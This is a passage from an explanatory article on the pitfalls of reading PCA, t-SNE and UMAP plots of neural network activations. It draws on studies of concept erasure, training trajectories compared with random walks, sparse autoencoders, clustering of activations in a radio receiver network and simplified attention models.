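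A before-and-after plot of activations could easily miss the difference between removing a concept and only redirecting the word for it. If every input is a prompt that contains the word "dog", redirecting the word may move all the points, and the second panel will look like successful removal. The plot should also include activations from optimised prompts and unfinished pictures of dogs. If those points still form the original group, the model probably still represents dogs.

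Lu and colleagues compared the pictures that edited models drew in place of the erased subject. Methods that seemed to destroy the model's knowledge often produced one consistent replacement, while methods that redirected the prompt produced more varied ones. In a plot of these pictures, a compact new cluster might therefore indicate more thorough erasure than scattered points would. The researchers caution that consistency is not a reliable sign, because redirecting a prompt can also produce it.

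## Judging plots of training, fine-tuning and learned features

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks also use these plots to show that something has appeared, such as a phase of training, a newly learned distinction or a family of related concepts. Groups of points that match labels are still good evidence. But smooth curves and well-separated clusters can appear even when the data contain no phases or families.

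### Paths through training

To plot a model's path through training, a researcher saves copies of it at regular intervals, represents each copy as a vector and runs PCA on the vectors. The vector may contain the model's weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The plot usually shows a smooth curve with bends that can look like phases of learning.

A random walk produces the same kind of curve, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Each step of such a walk goes in a random direction, regardless of the earlier steps. If there are far more dimensions than steps, any two steps are almost at right angles. With steps of length 1, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then simply the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same distances between their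 points, and PCA draws nearly the same picture of each. After t of n steps, the position on axis k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n) / k.

For a walk of 1,000 steps, this gives the following positions, in arbitrary units:

| Steps taken | First axis | Second axis | Squared distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 0 | 250 |
| 500 | 0 | −0.50 | 500 |
| 750 | −0.71 | 0 | 750 |
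| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

The points lie on a parabola. Their position on the second axis falls until halfway through the walk and then returns to where it began, even though the walk keeps moving away from its start. If these were copies of a model saved during unlearning, a reader might conclude that the model forgot something and then recovered it.

The share of variance can be just as misleading. In a long random walk, axis k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first axis and 15% for the second. The first two axes therefore account for 76% of the variance even though the walk has no direction, so the same total in a plot of training doesn't show that training follows a simple path.

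Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They recorded the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps from the start, middle and end of training. The paths looked almost identical to random walks, except that the first axis accounted for more of the variance, particularly at the end. This suggests that the steps had a small component in a consistent direction, or drift.

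Even a small drift greatly increases the first axis's share of the variance. If each of 1,000 steps combines a random movement of length 1 with a movement of 0.1 in a fixed direction, the first axis accounts for about 93% of the variance, compared with 61% for a random walk without drift. To measure drift without PCA, one can compute the cosine of the angle between the model's total movements in the first and second halves of training. It is close to 0 for a random walk without drift and 0.83 in this example.

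If one step is much longer than all the others, PCA's first axis will separate the copies saved before that step from those saved after it, and will account for nearly all the variance even without drift. A fair comparison therefore needs random walks with the same step lengths as the real path.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of how to compress text for language models, compares real paths with random walks. It builds each random walk by shuffling the lengths of the real steps and giving each a random direction, then counts the axes needed to explain 99% of the variance. For models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed slightly fewer axes than the random ones. For a model with 8 billion, the real path needed 83 of 4,096 axes, and the matching random walk needed even fewer. In ordinary training, where steps often shrink over time, it would be better to keep the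 lengths in their original order, because large early steps can shape the plot by themselves.

A bend in the curve needs separate evidence that something happened at that point. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of small networks during training and warns that apparent turning points may be artifacts. It treats the trend in its plots as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar kinds of input show a matching trend. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with recordings of brain activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's work on how methods like PCA can make a misleading pattern look simple and intuitive.

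t-SNE can also produce misleading paths. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses it to plot the training of Pythia language models in three dimensions. The paths look like spirals, which the paper attributes mainly to the visualization.

### Groups that appear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning figures often show points of different colours mixed together before fine-tuning and separated after it. The earlier mixing is weak evidence that the model didn't already represent the distinction the colours mark, because fine-tuning may only have enlarged an existing difference.

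In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, the direction that distinguished the two classes had a variance of 5 and did not appear in the PCA plot, because two unrelated directions each had a variance of 100. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies every activation's position along the class direction by five. The gap between the classes and the spread within them both grow fivefold, so the best linear classifier is still right 97.7% of the time. But the variance along the class direction rises to 125, so that direction becomes PCA's first axis. Two groups now appear in the plot, although the activations contain no more information about the classes than before.

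A researcher can check whether a distinction is new by training one probe on the model before fine-tuning and another on the model after it, then testing both on inputs that weren't in the fine-tuning data. If the first probe is accurate, the model's activations already contained the information before fine-tuning.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides both a plot and measurements, but it compares two separately trained networks, not one network before and after fine-tuning. Both are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, which researchers hope corresponds to something recognisable, such as dogs. The list for one input is called its sparse code.

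An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct the activations, in this case those of an image generator. Kim and colleagues add a layer to the encoder, the part that produces the codes. They also use labels for 20 subjects to train their autoencoder to make codes similar if they share a label and different if they don't. In their UMAP plots, the subjects overlap when the codes come from the ordinary autoencoder and form clear islands when they come from the new one.

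They also measured how well the codes could be assigned to subjects using the centre of each subject's codes, and how similar those centres were to each other. Finally, they suppressed the features selected for a subject and checked how often a classifier no longer recognised it in the generated pictures. These results come from autoencoders trained on an eighth of the prompts:

| Autoencoder | Assignment to subjects | Similarity between centres | Subject successfully removed |
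|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.73 | 58.1% |
| With labels only | 0.98 | 0.71 | 83.8% |
| With the extra layer only | 0.94 | 0.64 | 47.6% |
| With both | 1.00 | 0.06 | 95.6% |

The overlap in the first UMAP plot is misleading, because the ordinary codes already distinguished the subjects well. The similarity between the centres changed most, but it isn't a reliable guide to whether the features are useful either. Adding labels alone hardly changed the similarity but made removal much more successful, while adding the extra layer alone reduced the similarity and made removal less successful.

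The clear islands are also unsurprising because the training used the labels. The plotted codes came from the same 80 prompts per subject used in training, without the words that specified an artistic style. As a harder test, Kim and colleagues trained the method on 25 artistic styles and tested it on 25 others for which it had no labels. Removal succeeded 97.0% of the time for the familiar styles and 72.6% for the new ones, compared with 99.8% and 51.0% for the ordinary autoencoder. The method did better than the ordinary autoencoder on new styles, but a plot of the training styles would have overstated how well it works on them.

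### Maps of learned features

Some maps show one point for each feature instead of each input. A point's position usually depends on the direction in which its feature changes the activation, so features with similar directions lie near each other. Researchers may label the clusters as families of concepts, such as animals or programming terms. But two features with similar directions may respond to different inputs, and UMAP may have exaggerated the gap between two families.

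Such claims can be tested on the features themselves. Kim and colleagues counted how many of the features selected for each subject were shared between any two subjects, and compared the features' directions. Many subjects shared features in the ordinary autoencoder, so suppressing one subject could damage another. No subjects in the main comparison shared features in Kim and colleagues' autoencoder. They also trained probes on the few best features for each subject. Probes using their autoencoder's features got good results with one or two features per subject, while probes using the ordinary autoencoder's features needed more and still did worse.

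Clustering UMAP coordinates is riskier than looking at them, because the clustering program treats every false gap as real. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, which studied whether the activations of a network that decodes radio signals formed groups corresponding to physical conditions, such as signal strength relative to noise.

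They used HDBSCAN, a program that finds dense groups of points and leaves the rest unassigned. Each input produced many activations, so they also tried a shorter summary of how the values in each of the layer's channels were distributed. The table shows the results for 40,000 inputs at the network's last layer, with a minimum of five inputs per cluster. UMAP reduced the data to five dimensions.

| Data given to the clustering program | Clusters | Unassigned inputs |
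|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 | 40,000 |
| Raw activations after UMAP | 473 | 30,657 |
| Summaries | 139 | 21,420 |
| Summaries after UMAP | 1,176 | 16,383 |

With UMAP, the program assigned more inputs to clusters, but the 1,176 clusters had no clear physical meaning. The 139 found without it were easier to interpret, since they lay at the noisiest and clearest ends of the range. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP split continuous data into pieces. The program found no clusters without either summaries or UMAP, so the comparison doesn't show that raw activations are best for clustering.

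The evidence for separate groups was even weaker at an earlier layer. Without UMAP, the program found eight clusters in the summaries, one with 33,063 inputs and seven with 5 to 14 each. After UMAP, it found 1,014 clusters. The number of clusters also depended heavily on the settings. With a simpler kind of summary at the last layer and a minimum of nine inputs per cluster, reducing the data to 10 dimensions gave 625 clusters, and reducing it to 15 gave two.

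Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the activations formed a continuum. Their two-dimensional UMAP plots showed this well when coloured by signal-to-noise ratio, which changed gradually along a path. A gradient is evidence for the same reason that separated colours are. This gradient also makes physical sense, because conventional receivers adjust gradually to noise.

The same plots showed no clear pattern for delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the echoes of a signal arrive. The plots could again have missed information in the activations, but the researchers also trained networks to predict delay spread from the activations, and those networks mostly predicted values near the average. The result is plausible because the signal's bandwidth was too narrow to distinguish echoes less than about 174 nanoseconds apart, and most of the delay spreads were shorter than that.

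At one layer, users' slower devices seemed to sit nearer the centre of the plot. The researchers noted that this was only a visual impression. They tried and failed to predict device speed from two other layers, but did not test the pattern at this one.

### Simplified views that fail on new inputs

A PCA plot of activations can suggest that a model relies on only a few directions. To test this, researchers can remove all the other directions and see whether the model still works. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) does this for a small network that had learned both an easy and a hard property of its inputs. With only the first two principal components, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard one. A two-dimensional PCA plot would therefore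 have shown the easy property but not the hard one.

A simplified model that passes this test may still fail on different inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be many positions earlier. It does this using attention, which compares a vector for the current token (the query) with vectors for earlier tokens (the keys).

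Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys to a few dimensions with a method closely related to PCA. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who tested only familiar arrangements would have concluded that the four dimensions explained the model.

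A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because other clues in real code help to predict the brackets.

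Such gaps may arise because the researchers chose the dimensions using familiar inputs, which may not vary in the directions that matter for new inputs. They may also arise because a feature can matter a great deal on difficult inputs but account for little of the variance. Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the bracket model to attend only to the best-matching token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested sequences.

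The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. Still, the results suggest that a plot of an edited model should include held-out prompts of different kinds from those that guided the edit. Rephrased prompts, for example, might bring out supposedly forgotten material along directions that the original prompts don't reveal.

### Plots that suggested the right test

The bracket study also shows how a plot can be useful. When Friedman and colleagues coloured the projected queries and keys by nesting depth, they saw that odd and even depths lay on opposite sides of one axis. If the model relies on this difference, it should rarely confuse brackets one level apart, but it may confuse brackets two levels apart.

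The model's mistakes on deeply nested sequences fitted this pattern. When it attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was often two levels too high or too low. These errors were evidence, independent of the projection, of the specific weakness the plot had suggested.
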